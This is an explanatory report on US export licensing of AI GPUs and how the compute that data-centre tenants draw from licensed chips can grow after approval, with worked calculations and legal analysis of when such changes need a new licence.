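# When exported GPUs are used beyond what their export licence anticipated

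## What an export licence for GPUs covers

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient abroad for a stated use. Companies train and run most large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and in most of the world the export licence that matters for these processors is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications.

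Suppose BIS approves a shipment of 4,000 GPUs to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The application names the company that runs the data centre and describes the use as computing for local businesses. Two years later, a foreign AI company that the application didn't mention and the reviewers never considered rents 3,000 of the GPUs. This is an example of drift, in which the computing power ("compute") supplied to a user grows or changes after the licence decision, without a new shipment or a new decision. Whether a case of drift is lawful depends partly on what the licence covered.

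### Which chips the United States controls, and why

BIS first imposed controls on advanced computing chips in October 2022 and reworked them a year later. The controls have mainly restricted where the chips go, although BIS's concern has always been what they compute. BIS (2023) explained that the chips help in developing weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, both directly in supercomputers and through the AI models that developers train on them. Its stated worry was China's military modernisation. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, also lists cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation as dangers. (It uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where others write "AI", following an executive order.)

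Each entry on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. ECCN 3A090 covers the advanced chips themselves, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain them, including the servers in which operators usually buy GPUs. Entries ending in ".z" cover products that contain such a chip but belong mainly under another heading. The November 2026 rule's control on data centres applies to all of these and to the related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

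BIS grades the chips largely by total processing performance (TPP). The calculation takes the greatest number of operations the chip can perform in a second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The H100 is about half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the product is the same. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely for handling shorter numbers.

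The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, so if the 4,000 GPUs in the example are H100s, their combined TPP is about 63 million. The November 2026 rule uses the same unit for its threshold of 12 million. TPP measures capacity (how fast the available GPUs can work), not computation (the total number of operations they carry out over time). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 whether it runs at its peak rate for 30 days, performing about 5 × 10²¹ operations on 8-bit numbers, or sits unused for those 30 days and performs none.

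### Why US rules follow a chip abroad

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, covers all items of US origin "wherever located", so shipping a GPU through a third country does not remove it from US control. It also covers certain foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, so a GPU fabricated in Taiwan can fall under US rules without ever having been in the United States. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advisory *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, the controls attach to the hardware in perpetuity, and a data-centre company outside the United States can be liable for breaking them.

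The EAR regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is ordinarily a shipment out of the United States. BIS defines a reexport as the shipment or transmission of a covered item from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. The end user is whoever finally uses the item, and the end use is what they use it for. An in-country transfer can therefore happen without the GPU being moved, though whether a new customer using the GPU over the network counts as one is a harder question.

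Data centres make the end user harder to identify because they split a role that the licensing forms treat as one. The operator is the company that runs the data centre where the GPUs are installed. A tenant is a customer that uses the operator's GPUs without owning them, usually by remote access (over a network from another location). In a licence application, BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. The section containing this definition dates from 2000, and BIS last amended it in 2008. The definition suits a machine tool well enough because the factory that receives the tool also uses it, but when a GPU is rented, the operator receives it and the tenant uses it.

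Whether a shipment of a covered chip needs a licence depends first on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and exporters of advanced GPUs need a licence for most countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The United Arab Emirates is in D:4, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up elsewhere.

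Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the customer. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced GPUs to a D:5 company, which is one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm is therefore a D:5 company, and the exporter needs a licence even if the data centre is in a country where exports would otherwise need none.

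Some duties arise only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a fact, such as who will use the chips. Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and awareness that the fact is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's disregard of warning signs. An exporter may therefore have knowledge if it hears that a little-known operator has already promised its whole capacity to one undisclosed customer and deliberately avoids asking who the customer is.

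### From application to licence

Under BIS's *Part 748*, only a person in the United States may apply for a licence to export from there, but the foreign company involved in a reexport may apply itself. The applicant files online and must disclose the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction. If the applicant is unsure whether someone is a party, the guidance is to name them anyway and describe their function. The standard roles are the purchaser, any intermediate consignee (such as a freight agent who takes possession along the way), the ultimate consignee who receives the goods, and the end user. In the Emirates example, the operator could fill every role except the freight agent's, and the applicant could not name tenants who had not yet signed up.

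On the licence application form, the applicant describes the goods, including their classification, quantity and value, and states their destination and purpose. The form's instructions, as published by the online law library Chan Robles, define the ultimate consignee as whoever takes delivery of the goods for the purpose entered in another box. The recipient and stated purpose are usually enough to show how an ordinary industrial product will be used, but "cloud computing services" could describe almost anything a GPU can do.

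BIS may also require supporting documents about the foreign parties and what will happen to the goods. Foreign governments issue some of these documents, and the purchaser or ultimate consignee signs others. The standard wording of the signed statements, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, an online copy of the regulations, acknowledges that BIS does not authorise a reexport or in-country transfer merely by accepting the statement, even if the signatories have written that they intend one. To get that permission, the applicant must specifically request it in the licence application.

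For some chips bound for China and Macau, the licence application must cover more than the named recipient. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route in January 2026 for chips such as Nvidia's H200 to reach both places. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The applicant must list the remote end users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The application must also set out the recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which an operator uses to establish who its tenants are and who owns them. Reviewers can therefore see tenants, or at least those the applicant can identify when filing.

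Once BIS has registered the application, it has nine days to approve it, return it, give notice that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments. BIS's *Part 750* gives the Departments of Defense, Energy and State the right to review any application. A department that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee, and a department that disagrees with the committee's decision can appeal, ultimately to the President. The whole process must end within 90 days, not counting time spent on certain steps, such as requesting a foreign government's assurance about the end use or carrying out a pre-licence check, in which the government confirms that the recipient exists, is reliable and matches its description in the application.

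The strictness of the review depends on which policy applies. Applications to export the H200-class chips just described from the United States to users in China or Macau get case-by-case review. Other applications to send advanced GPUs to D:5 countries or D:5 companies face a presumption of denial. If BIS intends to deny an application, it tells the applicant why and describes any changes that might allow approval. The applicant has 20 days to respond.

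An approval covers the items, end uses and parties that appear in the application and any letters of explanation, unless a condition narrows it further. This rule is central to the question of drift because it defines what BIS has allowed by the applicant's own description. If the applicant misstated or concealed a material fact, the licence is void from the day of issue. If the description was honest but later became inaccurate, the legal effect depends on the rules about changes of use.

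BIS sets a maximum quantity and dollar value for the goods on a licence. The exporter may exceed the value by up to 10 per cent in some circumstances, but not the quantity, so an exporter who wants to send 5,000 GPUs on a licence for 4,000 must go back to BIS. The exporter must also go back if a company named on the licence merges or changes owner before shipping is finished. Part 750 sets no standard limit on how many hours the GPUs may run or how large a share of them one customer may take. BIS can add such limits as conditions, which the exporter must then pass on in writing to the parties they bind.

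Licences generally last four years. This period limits when GPUs can be shipped, and those shipped under the licence stay subject to the EAR after it expires. If BIS later changes the rules so that the same chip could go to the same place without a licence, the old conditions no longer bind the exporter or the recipient, although the chip remains subject to the EAR. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice and order the return of a shipment already on its way. The EAR's section on revocation does not provide for recalling GPUs that are already installed.

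### Three lawful routes and the records they leave

An individual licence leaves the fullest record of intended use: the application, the supporting statements, the letters of explanation and the conditions. BIS has all of it, and the exporter must keep a copy. Outsiders normally see none of it, because BIS does not publish licensing information without senior officials' approval. A journalist or researcher who finds an unexpected tenant in a data centre can therefore seldom tell whether the application mentioned that tenant.

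GPUs can also be exported under a licence exception or a standing authorisation, which permits a category of shipments in advance. The October 2023 rule created one such exception, called Notified Advanced Computing. These exceptions may involve a notification or a certification to BIS, as Greenberg Traurig note, but the exporter does not file a full application for each shipment. The November 2026 rule abolished several of them. A standing authorisation can instead cover shipments to a particular foreign company, which BIS then calls a validated end user. Under an undated copy of the terms in *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*, such a company may use the items only for civil purposes, at its own facility or one it effectively controls, and may not pass them on without BIS's authorisation. The promise on file in these cases concerns a type of use or facility, and may include little about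 any particular batch of GPUs.

Finally, a shipment may need no licence at all. A British operator, for example, can usually receive GPUs without one, provided that no D:5 company is behind the purchase and the November 2026 rule's control on remote supply does not apply. Many buyers in Malaysia and Singapore could also do so until that rule took effect, because the government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025. US-headquartered companies can still receive GPUs in the five newly added countries without a licence, but the exporter must now report the transactions. For other shipments that need no licence, the records are the electronic export filing, the sales contract and whatever the seller asked the buyer about its plans. No official has approved a use for these GPUs, and BIS may have no statement of intended use to compare with what a tenant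 later does with them.

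## How the compute supplied to a user grows after delivery

A licence for 2,000 GPUs limits how many the exporter may ship. It doesn't settle how much computing a given customer will get from them. That also depends on how many of the GPUs the customer has and for how long, how hard they work, and how good the customer's software is. These factors multiply:

useful computation = capacity × share × time × utilisation × software efficiency

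Capacity is the combined peak rate of all the operator's GPUs, in operations per second. Share is the fraction of those GPUs that the tenant has, and time is how long the tenant has them. Utilisation is the fraction of their peak rate that the tenant's work achieves. Multiplying the four gives the tenant's computation as a number of operations.

Software efficiency adjusts that number for how much the tenant gets out of each operation, compared with a baseline such as the best methods available when BIS granted the licence. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls training computation multiplied by this efficiency gain "effective compute".

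Reviewers can normally judge capacity from the type and number of chips listed in a licence application. The application may contain little information about the other factors, all of which can change after delivery.

### An operator with 2,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator imports 2,000 Nvidia H100s. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) derives the chip's peak rate from its design. Each H100 has 132 processing blocks, each block can perform 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these figures gives about 989 trillion operations a second per chip.

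A tenant first rents 200 of the GPUs, a tenth of the operator's capacity, for 30 days. At 40 per cent utilisation:

200 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 7.91 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

7.91 × 10¹⁶ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations

The same tenant then takes 1,000 GPUs, half the capacity, for a year:

1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

3.96 × 10¹⁷ × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

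The tenant has five times as many GPUs for about twelve times as long, so its total computation rises roughly sixtyfold, even though the operator has received no new chips. Its capacity rises only fivefold, from about 3.2 million TPP to 15.8 million. For comparison, the November 2026 rule's threshold is 12 million.

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The first lease would therefore be enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 3.4 trillion tokens, and the second a model with 100 billion parameters on about 21 trillion tokens. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how to estimate training compute both from the hardware and from the model's parameters.

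The tenant would still be well behind the leading developers, whose largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) calculates that a run of that size would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, also at 40 per cent utilisation.

### Is 40 per cent realistic?

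The usual measure, model FLOPs utilisation, divides the operations that the model's own arithmetic requires by the number the chips could have performed at their peak rate in the same time, and it can't reach 100 per cent. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication continuously on an H100, limits on power and heat held the clock to an average of about 1.35 billion cycles a second, well below the maximum. In real training, the GPUs also spend time waiting for data from one another.

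*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends aiming for more than 40 per cent in training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports 56 per cent on 128 H100s. Other teams get much less. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on language models for Turkish law, reports medians of about 19 to 21 per cent on up to 400 H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18 per cent when the slow period after each restart is included.

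Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA examined the broadest sample, 608 training jobs on a commercial H100 cluster in August and September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs each, and their average utilisation was about 25 per cent. Utilisation averaged 35 per cent for jobs on 1,024 GPUs but was less than 14 per cent for the largest.

Utilisation of 40 per cent is reasonable for a well-tuned job, but assuming it lasts a whole year is generous. The tenant would get about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year at 20 per cent, and about 1.7 × 10²⁵ at 56 per cent. The sixtyfold increase holds at any of these rates, provided that utilisation is the same in both leases.

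### A larger share and a longer lease

Much of this growth is ordinary business and breaks no rules. For example, a start-up may rent a few servers to test a product, then rent more once it has customers. Whether a particular change needs BIS's permission depends on the parties, the use and any licence conditions.

In the 2,000-GPU example, the tenant's compute grows in the two simplest ways, through more GPUs and a longer lease. An operator can give a tenant more GPUs by reassigning servers when another customer leaves or by using idle ones. It can also extend the lease, which is easier to overlook because nothing changes in the data centre. If the tenant kept its original 200 GPUs for a year instead of 30 days, it would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, twelve times as many. Several short leases can also add up to one long training run, because developers save copies of a model during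 training and can resume from them.

The leading developers have grown partly in these ways too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It attributes the increase to more chips working in parallel, longer training and better chips. A tenant in an existing data centre may be able to get the first two without a new shipment, but better chips require one.

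The amount of computation a tenant gets can depend on where its GPUs are as well as how many it has. On a 512-GPU cluster, scattering a job across randomly chosen servers can make it two to three times slower because of network congestion, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. An operator can therefore give a tenant more computation by moving it to neighbouring servers, without changing the number of GPUs on the invoice.

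### New tenants, subtenants and owners

An operator can take on new tenants without increasing its total computation. When the first tenant's 30 days end, its 200 GPUs may go to a company that didn't exist when BIS reviewed the application. A tenant may also be a reseller, which rents GPUs in bulk and sells time on them to subtenants whom the operator never meets.

A new tenant can achieve more or less with the same chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that, because of differences in their own techniques, some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability. That is the extreme case, and the analysis covers a limited set of benchmarks and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But even a new tenant that needed half as much compute as the previous one would have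 the same effect as doubling the number of GPUs.

A company that buys the operator gains control over how the GPUs are divided among users. The sale by itself changes none of the five factors, and the GPUs, staff and customers may all be the same on the day it happens. As leases expire, however, the buyer could take all 2,000 GPUs for its own work, twice as many as the tenant in the example ever had. The buyer might also acquire a parent company several levels up, in which case the operator's name and address would still match the licence.

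### Linked sites and pooled purchases

An operator with several data centres can connect them into a single cluster for one tenant. The simplest way to train across sites is data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and the sites regularly combine the resulting changes. Links between cities are slower than links within a building, so the software first adds up the changes within each site and sends only the totals over the long link, while the GPUs continue calculating.

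NVIDIA tested a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The two sites together achieved over 96 per cent of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell only from 51 to 49 per cent. NVIDIA was demonstrating its own software on a single cloud company's infrastructure, so a less expert operator with poorer links should expect a larger loss.

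Leading developers already train models across several data centres. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), although the distances between the sites aren't public. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes its connected data centres as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

Sites with weaker connections can exchange model updates less often, but the model may perform worse. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small proof-of-concept run on three supercomputers with different hardware and networks. When exchanges were infrequent, communication added only 6 per cent to the work. But after 20,000 training steps, the model had a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for one trained at a single site (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Larger models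 may behave differently. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a far bigger run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to enlarge individual data centres first.

The tenant may link the GPUs itself. *CrossPipe* (2025) notes that cloud companies often can't offer a large block of GPUs in one region. This gives customers a practical reason to combine GPUs from several regions.

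An operator can also pool licensed chips with ones it buys later. The later purchase involves a shipment, which may have its own licence, but the original chips become part of a larger system without any new decision about them. If the operator in the example adds 3,000 H100s, a tenant could use 5,000 at once, even if reviewers considered only 2,000 in one case and 3,000 in the other. The new chips might come from a supplier outside US control. Mixed hardware makes training harder to coordinate but doesn't rule it out, as the three-supercomputer run showed.

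An operator's later purchases could soon provide more computing power than the licensed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so an operator that kept pace with the market would buy more capacity each year than it bought the year before.

### From running models to training them

GPUs used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, can generally also train models. A tenant that rented GPUs to run a customer-service chatbot can start training its own model by loading different software.

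How far an operator can switch GPUs from inference to training depends largely on the network. As Heim and Egan explain, an inference service can run many separate copies of a model, each on a small group of GPUs and possibly in different data centres. Large-scale training needs fast connections among many GPUs. An operator that installed such a network from the start has a cluster ready for training, whatever its first customers used it for. Switching to training may also increase the total number of operations, because demand for a chatbot can fall at night, whereas a training job can run around the clock.

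The boundary between training and inference has become less clear. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes moving work dynamically among the company's connected sites, including initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives, so part of the training is running the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the speed of reinforcement learning can depend on the supply of completed attempts. A group of GPUs that seems to be doing inference may therefore be producing data for a training run elsewhere in the cluster.

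### More from the same chips

Better software can raise utilisation, so that the chips perform more operations in the same time. Pedersen and colleagues describe a team that was training a robotics model on 256 H100s with a debugging option left on. The GPUs spent most of each training step waiting for unnecessary checks. Removing the option raised utilisation 2.5-fold, equivalent to adding 384 GPUs.

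The software for running models (inference software) also changes quickly. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) count more than 70 contributions to this software that used their benchmark as a guide. In August 2026, one set of improvements moved Nvidia's B200 ahead of a competing AMD chip in performance per dollar on a popular Chinese model.

Better methods can also reduce the number of operations needed for a given result. This is the software-efficiency factor, and researchers disagree widely about how fast it grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's newsletter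 post gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between two and fifty. It also cautions that the data are sparse and that much of the gain may come from better training data instead of better algorithms.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that inference efficiency rises about threefold a year, based on the fall in the price of using openly available models, excluding the part due to cheaper hardware. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes this figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concludes that the training and inference estimates roughly agree.

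A cautious estimate is that better methods triple what each operation achieves every year. If the tenant in the example keeps its 1,000 GPUs for a second year, it performs another 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, but they achieve what would have taken about 3.7 × 10²⁵ a year earlier. If this improvement continued for four years, the usual life of a licence, each operation would achieve 81 times as much. That is more than the sixtyfold increase from the larger share and longer lease, though only for a tenant that keeps up with the best methods.

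Larger tenants may gain more from newer methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Most of the smaller improvements they tested each gave less than a twofold gain. If newer methods also work better at larger scale, a tenant that moves from 200 GPUs to 1,000 gets more operations and more benefit from each one. This is tentative, because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and every serious tenant already has the transformer.

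### What the operator can and cannot see

Operators have good records of how much compute their tenants rent. They need the chip type and the number of chip-hours for billing, and they usually know the type of cluster and network because the customer has to order them, as Heim and Egan point out. They know much less about what the compute is used for. An operator can ask the tenant but will struggle to check the answer, and some operators offer "confidential computing", which prevents them from inspecting the tenant's work.

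| Path of drift | What the operator can see | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share | GPUs assigned and billed | Whether the tenant also rents elsewhere |
| Longer lease | Contract dates and chip-hours | Whether the work is one long training run or many small jobs |
| New tenant | The company that signs the contract | Who ultimately owns or directs it |
| Subtenants | The reseller's total use | The reseller's customers |
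| Linked sites | Connections between its own data centres | What the tenant runs at other operators' sites |
| Pooled purchases | Its own stock of chips and how it connects them | Chips that a tenant adds from another operator |
| Inference to training | The type of cluster and patterns of network traffic | The model and its purpose |
| Sale of the operator | Its immediate new owner | Investors further up the chain |
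| Better software | How busy the GPUs are, if it collects the readings | How much the tenant achieves with each operation |

Improvements in software efficiency are the hardest to detect, because a tenant with a better algorithm can use the same chips for the same hours and pay the same bill. Higher utilisation is easier to observe, because counters on the chip record how busy its arithmetic units are, and nobody has to examine the tenant's code. The counters can be more reliable than the tenant's own figures. Pedersen and colleagues found a 288-GPU job with 54 per cent utilisation according to its software but about 26 per cent according to the counters.

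A single operator's records don't show a customer's total compute if the customer divides its work among several operators. Heim and Egan compare this practice to "structuring" in finance, where people break up transactions to avoid attention. A company could rent 200 GPUs from each of five operators, perhaps through different subsidiaries, and have 1,000 GPUs while each operator had a record of only 200.

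## When a change of use needs a new licence

No general rule in US law requires a customer to get a new export licence to get more computing out of GPUs already delivered. Under BIS's *Part 736*, which contains the EAR's ten general prohibitions, people may deal in controlled items without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. A change in how someone uses installed GPUs needs a new licence only if it amounts to a further export, reexport or in-country transfer, the EAR requires a licence for that transaction, and the existing licence does not already cover it.

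Even if a change of use needs no new licence, it may breach a condition of the original one. It may also make a statement to BIS out of date, in which case whoever made the statement has to correct it. The November 2026 rule added a separate control on supplying compute to D:5 companies. It did not amend the parts of the EAR on licence scope, general prohibitions and violations, so those parts still govern most other changes of use.

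### Is the change a transfer?

The EAR defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. Read literally, this definition covers a company that switches its GPUs from medical research to missile design, even if the GPUs stay in the same room and the same staff use them.

BIS adopted this definition in June 2016, probably without rented processors in mind. Its stated concern in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* was that the dual-use and arms-export rules had developed separately and often used different words for similar aims.

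In its guidance on reexports, BIS describes an in-country transfer more narrowly, as a "shipment, transmission, or release" of an item from one person to another. The switch to missile design would not qualify, because nothing passes to anyone else. Renting out GPUs that never leave the operator's racks might not qualify either. The regulation takes precedence over the guidance, but an operator accused of making an unlicensed transfer could cite the guidance in its defence.

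Many items need no licence for an in-country transfer, but advanced GPUs often do. In most countries where exporters need a licence to send them, including the United Arab Emirates, transferring them within the country generally requires one too. Elsewhere, whether a transfer needs a licence depends more on the recipient and the purpose. General Prohibition Five forbids knowingly transferring an item without a licence to an end user or for an end use that part 744 of the EAR prohibits. Part 744 covers nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, among other uses, and the companies on BIS's Entity List.

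A change that fits the description in the original licence application needs no further approval. BIS also lets the parties transfer items directly among end users whom the licence lists by name and location, unless the licence has a condition that only the original recipient can meet, such as a duty to file reports. An applicant that expects to serve three large customers can therefore name all three in the application.

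### Whom the conditions bind

General Prohibition Nine forbids violating the terms or conditions of a licence, and it applies to others besides the licence holder. How BIS words a condition determines who has to carry it out.

The exporter is responsible for the proper use of the licence and for every condition except those that BIS directs at someone else. If a condition limits the GPUs to civilian research without saying who must ensure this, the exporter is responsible, even though it may have no way of observing what happens in the data centre. According to Greenberg Traurig, most US export controls impose strict liability, meaning that BIS can find a violation without proving that the company knew of it.

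A licence condition can also apply to the operator as the ultimate consignee, as the KYC requirement for H200-class chips does in the Federal Register notice of January 2026. Some licences require the operator to acknowledge the conditions in writing. An operator that has done so will find it hard to argue later that the conditions applied only to the exporter.

The operator is also responsible for its own statements. BIS's *Part 764*, which lists the violations, treats every statement made to obtain or use a licence as "continuing in effect". Whoever made the statement must notify BIS immediately, in writing, once a reasonably prudent person would know that a material fact or intention has changed or may change. This duty does not expire, and it still applies after the goods have been delivered.

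Suppose the operator in the Emirates example signed a statement that its 4,000 GPUs were for local businesses, and the foreign AI company now asks to rent 3,000 of them. The duty to notify BIS probably arises during the negotiations, before the company runs anything. The provision doesn't require the operator to get permission or wait for an answer, and it doesn't require BIS to give one. An operator might also reasonably disagree with BIS about whether a particular tenant is "material".

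Someone who buys the GPUs from the operator has made no statement to BIS and may never have seen the licence. In the Emirates, however, the purchase is itself an in-country transfer that generally needs a licence, and BIS can attach the original licence's conditions to the new one. If the seller transfers the GPUs without a required licence, General Prohibition Ten may apply to the buyer. It forbids anyone to buy, store, use or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. In a provision about goods illegally sent to Libya, BIS states that the prohibition covers a "non-U.S. Third Party". Greenberg Traurig says such GPUs carry a "taint" that can make later use and resale unlawful too.

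A tenant that signed nothing is the hardest party to hold liable. It does not have to meet conditions directed at the operator, and it may not know that a licence exists. But it breaks the law if it uses the GPUs knowing of a violation. A tenant that rents a few servers through a website almost certainly lacks that knowledge, but a tenant has it if the operator suggests signing the contract through a local shell company because the licence excludes foreign customers.

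Operators can partly close this gap by contract. Greenberg Traurig recommend that operators have tenants certify their intended use, renew the certifications periodically, and reserve the right to audit tenants and end the lease if they violate the certification. These terms give the operator, but not BIS, a claim against the tenant, although a false certification would be useful evidence of what the tenant knew.

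### What a breach could cost

BIS appears to have published no penalty against an operator for renting out licensed GPUs in breach of a licence condition, so it is uncertain how severely it would treat such a breach. Under its penalty guidelines, BIS generally takes the value of the lease as the value of the transaction when a violation involves leased US goods. Greenberg Traurig put the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

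If a tenant rents 1,000 GPUs for a year at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the lease is worth:

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $17.5 million

If BIS treated the whole lease as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $35 million. For 200 GPUs over 30 days at the same price, the lease would be worth $288,000 and the maximum penalty would be $576,000. The argument over whether a cloud contract counts as a transfer of the hardware also applies to whether it counts as a "lease".

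Besides fining a company, BIS can issue an order denying its export privileges. The order may matter more than a fine to an operator that depends on American chips, because it could cut the operator off from new GPUs and from US parts for those it has. Criminal penalties, of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, apply only to people who break the rules wilfully.

### After the licence expires

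GPUs may outlast their export licences, which usually last four years. BIS lifts the licence conditions if the items stop needing a licence, but has no similar provision for expired licences. The conditions on GPUs already delivered therefore appear to continue, although the EAR do not state this explicitly.

An operator that wants to pass GPUs to another listed end user in the fifth year probably needs a new licence, because the old one no longer authorises transfers. The licence holder can ask for an extension while the licence is still valid, but BIS will not add a customer or otherwise change the parties as part of the extension.

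### Six changes tested

The table applies these rules to six changes at the Emirates data centre. It does not cover D:5 companies, whose use of the GPUs may come under the November 2026 rule.

| Change | Is a new licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| More hours for the same user | Clear: no, unless the licence limits use |
| A new purpose | Depends on the end use in the application |
| A new tenant | Unsettled, unless the licence specifies who may use the GPUs |
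| A tenant's affiliate | Clear if it takes the servers: generally yes. Unsettled if it only has remote access |
| Sale of the operator | Clear if the buyer acquires the GPUs directly: generally yes. Unsettled if it buys the company |
| Moving or pooling equipment | Mostly clear: usually no within the country, usually yes for a move to another country that needs a licence |

**More hours for the same user.** Suppose the application named a hospital group, which first uses 200 GPUs during the day and later runs them around the clock. The end user and end use are the same, so there is no transfer. The same is true if the group takes 1,000 GPUs for a year, even though its total computation rises sixtyfold. The answer could differ if the application gave figures, such as "200 GPUs for 30 days". Those limits are then arguably part of what BIS approved, and the applicant would at least have to report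 the change.

**A new purpose.** If the hospital group stops analysing scans and trains a general-purpose language model instead, its end use has changed in the ordinary sense, but whether it has changed legally depends on how specifically the application described it. "Artificial intelligence computing" covers both activities, while "analysis of medical images" covers only the first. The EAR set no rule for how specific the description must be, so an applicant that describes its end use precisely gets a narrower licence than one that describes it vaguely.

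When the foreign AI company rents the 3,000 GPUs, the operator still owns the hardware, maintains it and can switch it off. One view is that the operator is therefore the end user and the company is buying a service, just as a laboratory's clients buy test results without becoming users of its microscopes. BIS's narrower description of a transfer and its earlier opinions on cloud services support this view.

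But the end user is also supposed to be whoever "ultimately uses" the item, and only the tenant decides what the GPUs compute. The laboratory comparison weakens as the lease gets larger and longer, because a company that controls three-quarters of a data centre for several years is using it much as an owner would.

The November 2026 rule provides evidence for both sides. BIS requires a licence from the "party making the transfer" when a data centre starts supplying large amounts of compute to D:5 companies, so it evidently thinks remote supply can be a transfer. Yet it calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing controls did not go that far. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access deployments "contestable". For tenants outside the new rule, the operator's safest guide is the licence itself, which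 gives a clear answer if it lists the permitted tenants or requires BIS's approval for new ones.

**A tenant's affiliate.** A subsidiary is a separate legal person from its parent, and US export law generally treats it that way. ICPA (2009), an association of trade-compliance professionals, noted that companies with several branches or subsidiaries in one foreign country must seek authorisation for transfers between them. If a tenant owns servers in the data centre and gives them to its sister company, the end user has clearly changed. If the sister company only logs in to the servers, whether the end user has changed is as uncertain as it is for any other new tenant.

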